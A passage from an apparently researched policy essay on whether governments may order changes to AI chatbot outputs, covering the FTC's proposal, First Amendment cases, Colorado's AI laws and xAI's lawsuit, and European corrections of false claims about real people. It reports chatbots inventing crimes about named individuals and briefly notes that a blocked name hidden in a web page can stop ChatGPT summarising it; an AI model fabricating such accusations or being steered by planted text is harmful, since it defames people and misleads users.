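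The critics depend more heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social networks could remove or demote users' posts. Texas wanted to correct feeds that it thought were slanted against conservatives. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that it is "no job for government" to "un-bias" private expression. She reasoned that a company creates an expressive product of its own when it selects and arranges other people's posts and leaves out what it dislikes. The critics often quote this passage, and the FTC's aim does look a lot like the one Texas gave. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court regards what the agency calls steering as editing.

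*Moody* is less conclusive than the critics suggest. The Court struck down neither law and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Five of the nine justices, including Kagan, supported the whole discussion of feeds. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called everything beyond the narrow ruling non-binding. Law professor Goldman (2024) considers Kagan's opinion a "rousing celebration" of the First Amendment online. The Electronic Privacy Information Center reads the same opinion as careful and limited (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*).

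Kagan also said that not everything a platform does is expressive. In a passage that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, she contrasted Facebook's main feed with its direct messages, where the company only carries what one person sends another. By analogy, a program that transcribes a meeting probably involves less editorial judgement than a chatbot that explains abortion law.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote the majority needed, discussed the technology in more detail. In a passage The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, she wrote that if people decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to find and delete it, the First Amendment protects their choice even when the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that only shows each user what it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a person is still making the choice when a platform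 tells a large language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide what that means. The Nation (2024) took this as a sign that some algorithmic output may not be expression at all.

Chatbot behaviour can fall on either side of Barrett's line. When OpenAI's staff write that a model should refuse to help extremists, and then train it to refuse, the refusal carries out a human decision. When a model invents a scandal about an election candidate, no human chose that output. This is awkward for the FTC, because its proposal exempts honest errors and targets deliberate design, which has the best claim to protection under Barrett's reasoning.

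Courts have not uniformly accepted that chatbot output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage of the case to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. Lower courts have been friendlier to search engines, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), a New York federal court held that the First Amendment protected a Chinese search engine accused of leaving out pro-democracy material. As that case shows, this doctrine protects a company's slant, even one that most Americans would dislike.

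The users' right may be a stronger basis for protection than a speaker's right. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. A court could likewise protect access to a chatbot's answers without deciding whether the machine, or the company behind it, is the speaker. The users' right would not obviously help a company that had lied to its users about how it made the product.

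### Whether the rule turns on opinion or concealment

The FTC can reply that its proposal doesn't punish any opinion, since it allows a chatbot to be openly slanted. On this view, the offence is hiding the slant, and hiding a conservative slant would be just as unlawful.

The critics respond by pointing to the agency's own examples, which single out aims associated with the left, such as equity. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say this marks one side of a political debate as disfavoured. The examples are good evidence of the agency's purpose and would matter in court. The three groups also argue that even a neutral standard would be viewpoint discrimination because it would stop developers from building a model around an outlook of their choice. That goes too far, because a ban on every hidden political instruction would treat left and right alike, though it would still depend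 on content and so face strict scrutiny.

A deeper problem is how to enforce the rule without judging opinions. Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue in *Comments of the R Street Institute* that officials would have to decide whether a company's stated ideology matched its code and its model's answers. The Cato Institute asks whether the FTC would call it distortion or accuracy if a model consistently favoured one view but gave strong evidence for it. It also asks how the agency would tell a political agenda from a hallucination, and whether a company could escape by saying a slanted answer was a mistake.

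These questions are very hard to answer for a disputed judgement, but easier when the evidence concerns the developer's conduct. If investigators found a written instruction to inflate the number of women in an eighteenth-century journal, they could check the number against the journal without needing a theory of fairness. So Szóka and colleagues overstate their case in saying that the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy in general. The FTC could police a few plain falsehoods this way, though it could not use the same method to decide whether a model's explanation of poverty gives too much weight to systemic racism.

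Government officials sometimes dispute well-established facts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the Trump White House has accused a former cybersecurity official of "baselessly" denying that the 2020 election was stolen, although Joe Biden won it. They also note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that the best evidence shows no causal link between vaccines and autism. A model that followed the US government's position on either subject would be less accurate.

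The groups say they would object just as strongly if a future commission used the same power over answers about climate science or American history. Cato imagines a developer that wants its model to emphasise biological sex and a later FTC that considers gender identity more important. This is a prediction about future officials, but it does not require unusual pessimism, because whoever wins the next election inherits the power over "ideological" distortion.

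### False advertising gets less protection

The best reply to the free-speech argument is that the First Amendment has never protected false advertising. Courts call speech commercial when it does little more than propose a sale, and the government may punish it for being false or misleading. But a chatbot's answer about the French Revolution is normally not commercial speech, even though the company charges for it, and false statements of that kind are often protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, in the case of a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. A general ban on false chatbot answers would conflict with that decision, unlike a ban on false claims about the chatbot itself.

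Critics of the proposal mostly accept the second kind of ban. They approve of the FTC's order against Workado, which had exaggerated how accurately its software could detect AI-written text, because anyone can test such a claim. Szóka and colleagues add that a chatbot might break the law by recommending a product without disclosing that its developer had a financial interest. They want the FTC to limit itself to cases like these.

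An accuracy slogan falls between an ordinary advertisement and the content it advertises. In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to act against Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, refused because the agency could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. Szóka and colleagues found that the *Encyclopedia Americana* once made an even grander promise of "accuracy" without political or religious bias "of any kind". The FTC has pursued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices but never over their objectivity.

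The FTC has occasionally challenged advertisements for books, and one case shows what a workable rule might look like. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), it sued a publisher over a book on treating diabetes. The federal court would not judge the book's medical theories, but it found two misleading claims in the advertising. The publisher had said that the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of the book was entirely about diet, and that it was scientifically proven to work in 28 days, although nobody had tested it. Applied to AI, this approach would let the FTC punish a company for falsely claiming that independent experts had tested its model for political bias, but a slogan like "truth-seeking companion" would be much harder to check.

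ICLE also argues that customers have had fair warning, citing the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which all say that answers may be wrong. These warnings help the companies less than ICLE suggests. The FTC's complaint is about deliberate errors, and a general warning about mistakes doesn't disclose that a developer made some of them on purpose.

The objection about remedies is stronger. A company that makes a false claim can normally comply with the law by dropping it. Under the FTC's theory, customers infer a promise of the best possible answer from the nature of AI, so deleting a slogan might not be enough. The company would have to redesign the model or publish a disclaimer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say this turns a rule about truthful advertising into control over the design of an expressive product.

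### Why a disclaimer may not solve the problem

Governments can require some disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to say so. This lenient rule usually applies only when the required information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerns the service on offer. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply it when California made clinics that opposed abortion post notices about where women could get one. Although the notices were factual, they concerned other providers' services and a controversial subject.

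The FTC's disclaimer would tell users that a system puts certain objectives ahead of the best answer. Critics say that statement is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. A developer that trains a model to avoid stereotypes probably thinks this improves the answers. To comply, it would have to announce that it had sacrificed quality to ideology, which is the government's opinion of its work. The critics compare this to making someone profess a belief, as in the flag-salute case.

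The comparison is fair if the FTC insists on that wording. It is less convincing if the company can describe its design in its own words, but the FTC has not said what wording would be enough. The ACLU warns that such an open-ended standard gives officials broad discretion to judge editorial decisions while appearing to judge only the notice.

Techdirt tests the disclaimer on Truthly, a chatbot that advertises its Catholic worldview and disclaims impartiality, but also claims that, unlike other AI, it "tells you the truth". The FTC might decide that the second claim cancels the disclosure, in which case Truthly could face enforcement for giving religious answers. A sensible agency would not bring that case, since people who download a Catholic chatbot know what they are choosing. But people who hold a worldview usually think it is true, so an honest description of their product may both disclose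 the slant and promise the truth.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest disclosures that might pass the *Zauderer* test, such as a model's training sources or its system prompt. The prompt already exists, so publishing it would not require the company to take a position. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They are more cautious about publishing scores on bias tests, because researchers still disagree about what many AI tests measure. Disclosing sources and prompts would help users without asking a federal agency to define ideology, but it would not reveal steering that developers do through training instead of the prompt.

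### When the government is the customer

The argument changes when the government is buying a model for its own work. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, who condemn almost everything else in the administration's policy, concede that the purchasing order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. EFF is harsher in its own post, where it calls the order an attempt to "strong-arm" companies into changing their models. Both statements can be true, since a lawful condition can still put heavy pressure on a supplier.

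The main precedent for the government is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Under federal rules, family-planning projects that received certain grants could not counsel patients about abortion. The Supreme Court upheld the rules, reasoning that the government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative. Clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate programme funded by someone else. An agency has an even simpler claim when it wants a chatbot to explain its benefits rules in a particular tone, because the chatbot speaks for the agency.

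The limit comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups feared that this would drive away the sex workers they worked with. The Court struck down the condition, holding that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded programme.

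Both cases concerned grants, which differ somewhat from purchases, but the distinction carries over fairly well. Suppose an agency asks a developer for a neutral system prompt on the version the agency's employees use, while the developer still sells a different version to everyone else. This is close to *Rust*. If the agency instead says it will buy only from companies whose public chatbots avoid certain ideas, the condition reaches speech the agency isn't paying for, as in the 2013 case. A company would also have a strong claim if an agency cancelled its contract because of the company's public statements. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protected a rubbish contractor who said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials.

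The line is hard to apply to training, because a company that sells one model to everyone would also give the public a model trained to an agency's requirements. A court would probably still judge the condition by what the contract required rather than by what the company did for convenience, so the condition could be lawful even though it changed everyone's answers.

The contract's exact wording therefore matters. Szóka and colleagues quote a purchasing clause, proposed by the government in June 2026, that would require a contractor to ensure that its model "is developed and monitored" in line with the Unbiased AI Principles. This seems to cover how the company builds the model, regardless of who uses it. Another sentence bans ideological judgements in the model's "Data Outputs", which could mean only the answers an agency receives. A clause limited to those answers would be much easier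 to defend.

Signing such a clause could also create a legal risk for suppliers, because the FTC might later quote a supplier's written promise of neutrality as evidence of what the company told its customers. Szóka and colleagues argue that this would be improper. Deception law treats a company's express claims as important because the company chose to make them, and a supplier does not freely choose words that the government requires.

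### Pressure without a formal order

Officials can also get an answer changed by making threatening requests. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) set out when this becomes unlawful. The National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights group, said that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pushed insurers and banks to stop doing business with it. She had sent them guidance letters about the risks of such ties, and had allegedly told one insurer that she would overlook other violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade people, but they may not coerce a private company into punishing speech for them.

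*Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Court decided about a month later, shows how hard such claims are to bring. Two states and five social-media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the pressure was lawful, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate these subjects and the plaintiffs could not tie particular removals to particular officials or show that they were likely to be harmed this way again. *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling* (2026) contrasts this ruling on who could sue with the Court's "less forgiving" view of Vullo's letters.

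Chatbot users would find it even harder than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* to prove that the government was responsible. People whose posts are removed know what was taken down, but a user who gets a softened answer never sees the original and cannot tell whether an official, a cautious company lawyer or a routine update changed it. The developer would know, but it may not want to sue a government that buys its products and can investigate it. In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, it would create a right to sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech.

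### The same limits apply to the states

Judges have applied the same principles to laws in Democratic-led states, so these protections do not serve only the administration's opponents. The ACLU cites challenges to state limits on deceptive election content in which federal judges in California (2025) and Hawaii (2026) ruled that AI-generated political speech has First Amendment protection. It also cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court saw this as forcing companies to give their views on fraught political questions, much like the complaint about the FTC's disclaimer.

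Some of the FTC's critics share its concern about Colorado's AI law. The Cato Institute says the law would push developers to train their models in a certain way or withhold outputs that might contribute to discrimination. Purnell and Thierer agree, but accuse the FTC of repeating Colorado's mistake by treating a company's own choice of ideology as if it were a government mandate. In a footnote that ICLE quotes, the FTC says the First Amendment would not allow a law restricting truthful speech because that speech might lead someone else to discriminate, but the agency did not apply similar scrutiny to its own proposal.

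The ACLU replies that most of what Colorado regulates isn't speech. It relies on *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women, because the columns helped employers do something illegal. On this view, software that rejects job applicants is part of a hiring decision, and a state may regulate it as it would a biased recruiter. The ACLU is right about software whose scores decide who gets an interview. Its case would be weaker if a state dictated how a general-purpose chatbot discusses discrimination, but Colorado's revised law largely doesn't regulate such conversations.

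## The case for ordering corrections of discrimination and false statements

Some people want governments to order changes to AI outputs because they think the outputs are unlawful or false. Civil-rights groups want states to make companies fix systems that rate people lower because of their race, sex, age or disability. Privacy campaigners in Europe want regulators to stop chatbots from producing false claims that real people committed crimes. Both groups say these corrections make AI more accurate, so a government that orders them is not distorting truthful output.

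The main American test has been in Colorado. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the state's 2024 AI law as the broadest any state had enacted on the use of AI tools in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Colorado replaced the law two years later, before it took effect.

### What Colorado first required

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about education, work, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination" in the uses they had intended or agreed to. They also had to tell business customers how they had tested for those risks,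 publish a public summary, and notify the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably discriminated. Businesses that used the systems needed risk-management policies and impact assessments. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opposes the law, quotes most of these provisions.

Algorithmic discrimination meant "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. Rejecting every job applicant over 55 is differential treatment. Differential impact, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others. For example, a hiring program that marks down gaps in a CV will probably mark down more mothers than fathers, even if nobody intended that. American law already restricts such rules in hiring,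 although an employer can usually defend one by showing that the job requires it.

xAI reads the definition as covering any statistical imbalance between groups. But the word "unlawful" suggests something narrower, namely imbalances that some other law already prohibited. On that reading Colorado was making developers look for breaches of existing standards, which is a much smaller step than inventing a new standard of fairness. Even so, the law made its own supporters uneasy. Polis wrote on signing it that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025.

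The law did not require or ban any particular statement. Whether it changed a model's outputs would have depended on what people used the model for. If a developer found that its program for scoring job applicants unlawfully marked down older people, reasonable care might well have meant changing the scores. A chatbot's explanation of why some neighbourhoods are poor would have fallen outside the duty unless somebody used it as a basis for a decision about a Colorado resident.

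### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It said Colorado was forcing it to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice. Much of the case rests on the same free-speech argument about editorial choices that critics make against the FTC. xAI also says that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders, that the law's key terms were too vague, and that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

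According to xAI, every way of meeting the duty of care would require changing Grok's training data, internal workings or fine-tuning. One example it gives is balancing training text, where a developer who finds "he worked as an engineer" adds "she worked as an engineer". A state would be causing a real change to the model, but the change wouldn't teach the model anything false, because plenty of women are engineers.

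The claim about "every" technique is also too strong. The duty covered only risks from intended and contracted uses, so a developer could have reduced that duty by restricting those uses. xAI's consumer terms already forbid using Grok for important automated decisions about credit, jobs or housing. Its business terms don't expressly ban this, and xAI says it is gaining customers who will use Grok to help with decisions in lending, insurance and housing. xAI's alternative to changing the model was therefore to give up some of that business, which would be a serious loss but is different from being told what to say.

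xAI is on firmer ground when it complains about the law's breadth. A system could count as a substantial factor if it generated "any content" that someone then used as a basis for a decision. xAI imagines a judge who asks an AI to list would-be law clerks in a spreadsheet with their law schools and grades. The list would be a basis for hiring, although the AI had not judged anybody.

xAI's other strong objection is to an exception in the definition of discrimination. Colorado did not count it as discrimination if a company used AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI calls this viewpoint discrimination because the state forbade some unequal effects and allowed others that it liked. The exception is narrower than xAI implies, because its wording covers who gets invited to apply and not who gets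 the job. But it still allowed companies to take race into account in one direction only, and the Supreme Court has been much less tolerant of such policies since it ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

Some of xAI's evidence that rival models are ideological is weak. A blogger asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get petrol for a car. Grok said to drive, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini said to walk, which xAI attributes to "eco-bias". It seems more likely that they overlooked the need to have the car at the station.

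On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, the Trump administration's first step in court against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) based its announcement on equal protection. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, divide the argument into two claims, that Colorado made developers discriminate and that it let them discriminate for the sake of diversity. The first claim assumes that a developer can prevent an unequal impact only by treating people differently according to race or sex. Some methods do treat people differently, such as setting a lower passing score for one group, but others, such as no longer penalising career gaps, change the rule for everybody.

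Bloomberg Government reports that the department and xAI both make the free-speech argument. That argument would cause problems for the administration in the long run. If every choice xAI makes in training Grok is protected expression, so is a rival's choice to train its model to avoid stereotypes, and the FTC's proposal would be hard to defend. xAI also objects to having to publish statements about bias, much as civil-liberties groups object to the disclaimer the FTC wants.

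The court has not had to decide any of this. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked it to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might change the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. His order protected companies from penalties and investigation for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while a case continues. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI was to file a new motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting implementing rules or new legislation. Because both sides requested the order, it is not evidence that the law was unconstitutional.

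### The law that replaced it

Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to people affected by automated decisions.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar outputs that materially influence decisions in areas such as work, housing, lending, insurance or health care. It excludes advertising, search and content moderation. It also excludes chatbots that give people information, if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their usage policies prohibit that use. A consumer version of Grok whose terms ban high-stakes decisions would probably qualify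 for this exclusion, but a version that xAI sold to a bank for assessing borrowers would not.

Developers must tell their business customers what a system is for, what categories of data they trained it on, where it is known to fail, and how a person should review its outputs. The business must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the business must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also tell that person how to correct wrong personal data and, as far as commercially reasonable, provide a human review. The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision and must look at the evidence instead of defaulting to the system's output.

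If a hiring system rejects a nurse because its records wrongly show that her licence has expired, she can have the record corrected and ask a person to reconsider. She can't require the employer to raise her score, because the law expressly exempts "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from correction. The right to correction therefore covers only facts that can be checked, and the law does not dictate what a model outputs.

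Some pressure to change outputs remains. Both developers and the businesses using their systems may be liable under the law when an automated decision leads to a discrimination claim, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the law also cancels contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory acts. A developer that cannot make its customers pay for its discrimination has a good reason to test its system for bias and fix what it finds. But the standard it must meet comes from civil-rights law, which applied to employers and lenders long before they used AI.

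Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on 11 August, scheduled a hearing for 26 October and must adopt final rules before January, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit could delay the statute's start date.

In October the suit was still pending and enforcement was still suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The article is not very reliable on the legislation, since it wrongly attributes impact assessments to the new law, but nothing suggests that a court has ruled on the merits. xAI mainly objected to a duty that no longer exists, so it would need a substantially different case against the new law. It will also face a new attorney general, Jena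 Griswold, who won the November election to succeed Weiser (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

### Can a state require what the FTC calls deceptive?

In its proposal of July 2026, the FTC warned that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's risk deceiving consumers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). If a state law requires deception that federal law forbids, federal law overrides the state law, which is called preemption. The FTC's main example was Colorado's original law, which the state had repealed seven weeks before the proposal (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

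The FTC's argument depends on three conditions. The state law must require a developer to change a model's outputs, the change must serve an aim that customers don't expect, and the developer must be unable to obey the law without misleading those customers. Colorado's new law does not meet the first condition because it does not require developers to change any output. The old law might have met it for some scoring systems.

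The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because under the FTC's own theory a company may pursue an unexpected aim if it says so clearly enough. A company could therefore adjust its model for Colorado and tell its customers. The old Colorado law even required developers to publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination. The FTC might fairly answer that a statement on a website is too easy to miss, but the remedy would then be a more prominent notice. There would be a true conflict only if a state forbade the notice or if no company could write an effective one.

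Twenty-one attorneys general, from 20 states and the District of Columbia, made the legal objection in a joint comment led by Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They quote the FTC's admission that its governing statute "does not expressly preempt state law". Congress has expressly displaced state law in other areas, such as cigarette labels. They also cite *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it. They say states have long enforced their own consumer-protection and discrimination laws alongside the FTC's, without the impossible choices the agency describes.

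The states can probably win on preemption by showing either that companies can comply with both laws or that a policy statement cannot displace a statute. They do not have to prove that their laws make AI more accurate.

The attorneys general need that argument for a different purpose, to answer the charge that they are ordering companies to produce falsehoods. They reply that training data, instructions and developers' choices all carry biases, so removing an unlawful one is ordinary quality control. One of their examples is a genetic tool for estimating patients' risk of disease, which worked less well for people who weren't white because its developers had trained it on a large but racially uniform data set. Better data on the patients it got wrong would presumably make the tool both fairer and more accurate.

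The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations give the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in a similar position. They call it bizarre to treat fixing that system as deceptive. If the two sets of applicants are equally likely to pay the rent, the system is wrong about one of them, and correcting the mistake makes its predictions more accurate. Cases are harder when the groups differ on the outcome a system predicts, because a correction for fairness can then conflict with some measures of accuracy.

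The attorneys general go too far when they say that none of these legal corrections reduces accuracy. They cite a company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle federal claims that its hiring software automatically rejected older applicants. The rejections would have been unlawful even if age had helped predict who would stay in the job. Legislatures sometimes forbid the use of a fact because using it is unfair, whatever it predicts. The attorneys general seem to recognise this, since they also describe such laws as value judgements made by voters' representatives. That is a good defence of anti-discrimination law, but it is different from a defence based on accuracy. The states would be more convincing if they said which one they were relying on in each case.

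Like the FTC, the attorneys general have to guess what customers think. They assume that people expect products to obey the law, but offer no survey to support this. The assumption seems fairly safe, particularly when the customer is a bank or employer that could be sued over the results of a scoring system it buys.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law points out that the FTC cites no case in which a company's effort to comply with a civil-rights or AI law deceived a consumer. But regulators, including the FTC itself, have pursued several companies over biased systems. In 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition. The committee fears that the proposal will lead companies to cut back on complying with older civil-rights laws as well. No company appears to have said that it has done so, and a cautious lawyer would be unlikely to advise a client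 to ignore a binding statute because of a non-binding proposal. A company might still drop voluntary bias testing.

The FTC exempts hallucinations, but the states would be stricter. In a footnote, the attorneys general warn that developers may eventually be able to prevent these errors, and that leaving them in would then be a choice. European regulators and courts already receive complaints about such errors when they concern a real person.

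### Correcting falsehoods about real people

Correcting a false statement about a named person or group is the narrowest kind of change a government can order, because it does not change the model's outputs on anything else.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process information about people to keep it accurate. Under Article 5, they must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay, given what they use it for. Article 16 gives individuals a right to demand a correction, even if the error is not damaging, such as a wrong date of birth. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

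Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and gone to prison for 21 years. He had done none of this, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the story more believable to anyone who knew him slightly. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on his behalf. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

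By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when people asked about individuals, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It also rejected the defence that OpenAI warns users about mistakes, since the GDPR does not let a company publish false personal data with a disclaimer. I find it very hard to see this demand as political manipulation, because the truth about Holmen does not depend on anyone's ideology and he would have the same right if the regulator disliked him.

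A difficult legal question is whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores statistical patterns and not information about individuals, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said the answer depends on the particular model. If the Hamburg authority is right, OpenAI could satisfy Holmen by keeping the false answer from reaching anyone, but if it is wrong, a regulator might require changes to the model.

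In September 2025, a Hamburg court ruled against xAI under the law protecting reputation and left the company to work out how to stop Grok repeating the claim about Campact. The order is strict in practice because a chatbot can word the same claim in countless ways, and each version could bring a fine. A Munich court took a similar approach in its May 2026 ruling against Google.

American law favors developers much more. A defamation plaintiff generally has to prove that the company published a false factual statement, that it was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Public figures must also show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, which is difficult when no employee saw it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The journalist checked, found the claim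 was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because, given its warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The Hamburg court took the opposite view of Grok, which xAI had advertised as fact-based.

Other American plaintiffs have stronger evidence of harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI search summary said that the state attorney general was suing the company. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. Plaintiffs in such cases usually ask for money, and American courts are reluctant to ban even defamatory speech, so a victory would put pressure on Google to fix its system but would not require a particular fix.

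A dispute over one false statement can also lead to a settlement that covers more than that statement. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Correcting the claim about Starbuck was a matter of accuracy, but his advisory role extended to how the chatbot handles politics in general. No government ordered this private settlement, but a regulator that negotiated a similar one would have gone well beyond correcting a false statement.

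### Why blocking a name does not correct a model

A newspaper can correct an online article by changing a sentence, but a language model contains no such sentence to change. ChatGPT put together a plausible story about Holmen from patterns it had learned from vast numbers of texts, presumably including reports of real murders in Norway, so there was no single document that OpenAI could remove from its training data. Retraining the model from the beginning would be very expensive, and the new model might produce a different falsehood about the same man.

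The quickest remedy is a filter that stops an answer when a particular name appears. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery he had in fact helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. ChatGPT also stopped at "David Mayer", a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

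A filter like this stops the libel, but it also hides true information about the person, including the fact that Hood was a whistleblower. It affects everyone with the same name, so a David Mayer who wanted help with his CV could not get it. Someone could also hide a blocked name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it. The filter doesn't change the underlying model, so another product that uses the model without the filter may still produce the false story.

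OpenAI ran into this problem in an earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024 for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The company said it could not correct the date. It could block the person's name, but that would also have suppressed everything else about them. Blocking may be acceptable for a private individual such as Holmen, but it would be a bad result for a politician, because a complaint about one small error could remove their whole public record from the chatbot's answers.

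Developers have better options, but none is complete. They can have the chatbot look people up before it answers, which seems to have stopped it from repeating the false story about Holmen. But the answers are only as reliable as the sources it finds, and for an obscure person there may be none. Developers can also add a correction to the system prompt, which is practical for one claim about Campact but not for thousands of complaints. Two other methods change the model itself. Developers can fine-tune it on correct answers, and researchers have developed ways to edit the parts of a model most closely linked to a fact. With either method, a correction that works for one wording of a question often fails for another, and it can change what the model says about related facts. A model that has learned to answer "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" correctly might still bring up his name when someone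 asks about fathers who killed their children.

A regulator can allow for these limits by ordering a result, such as that the model no longer make the false claim, and testing for it with many differently worded questions. The tests should also include questions whose true answers mention the person, because a developer that only blocked the name would fail those.

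## Political limits written into law in China and Brazil

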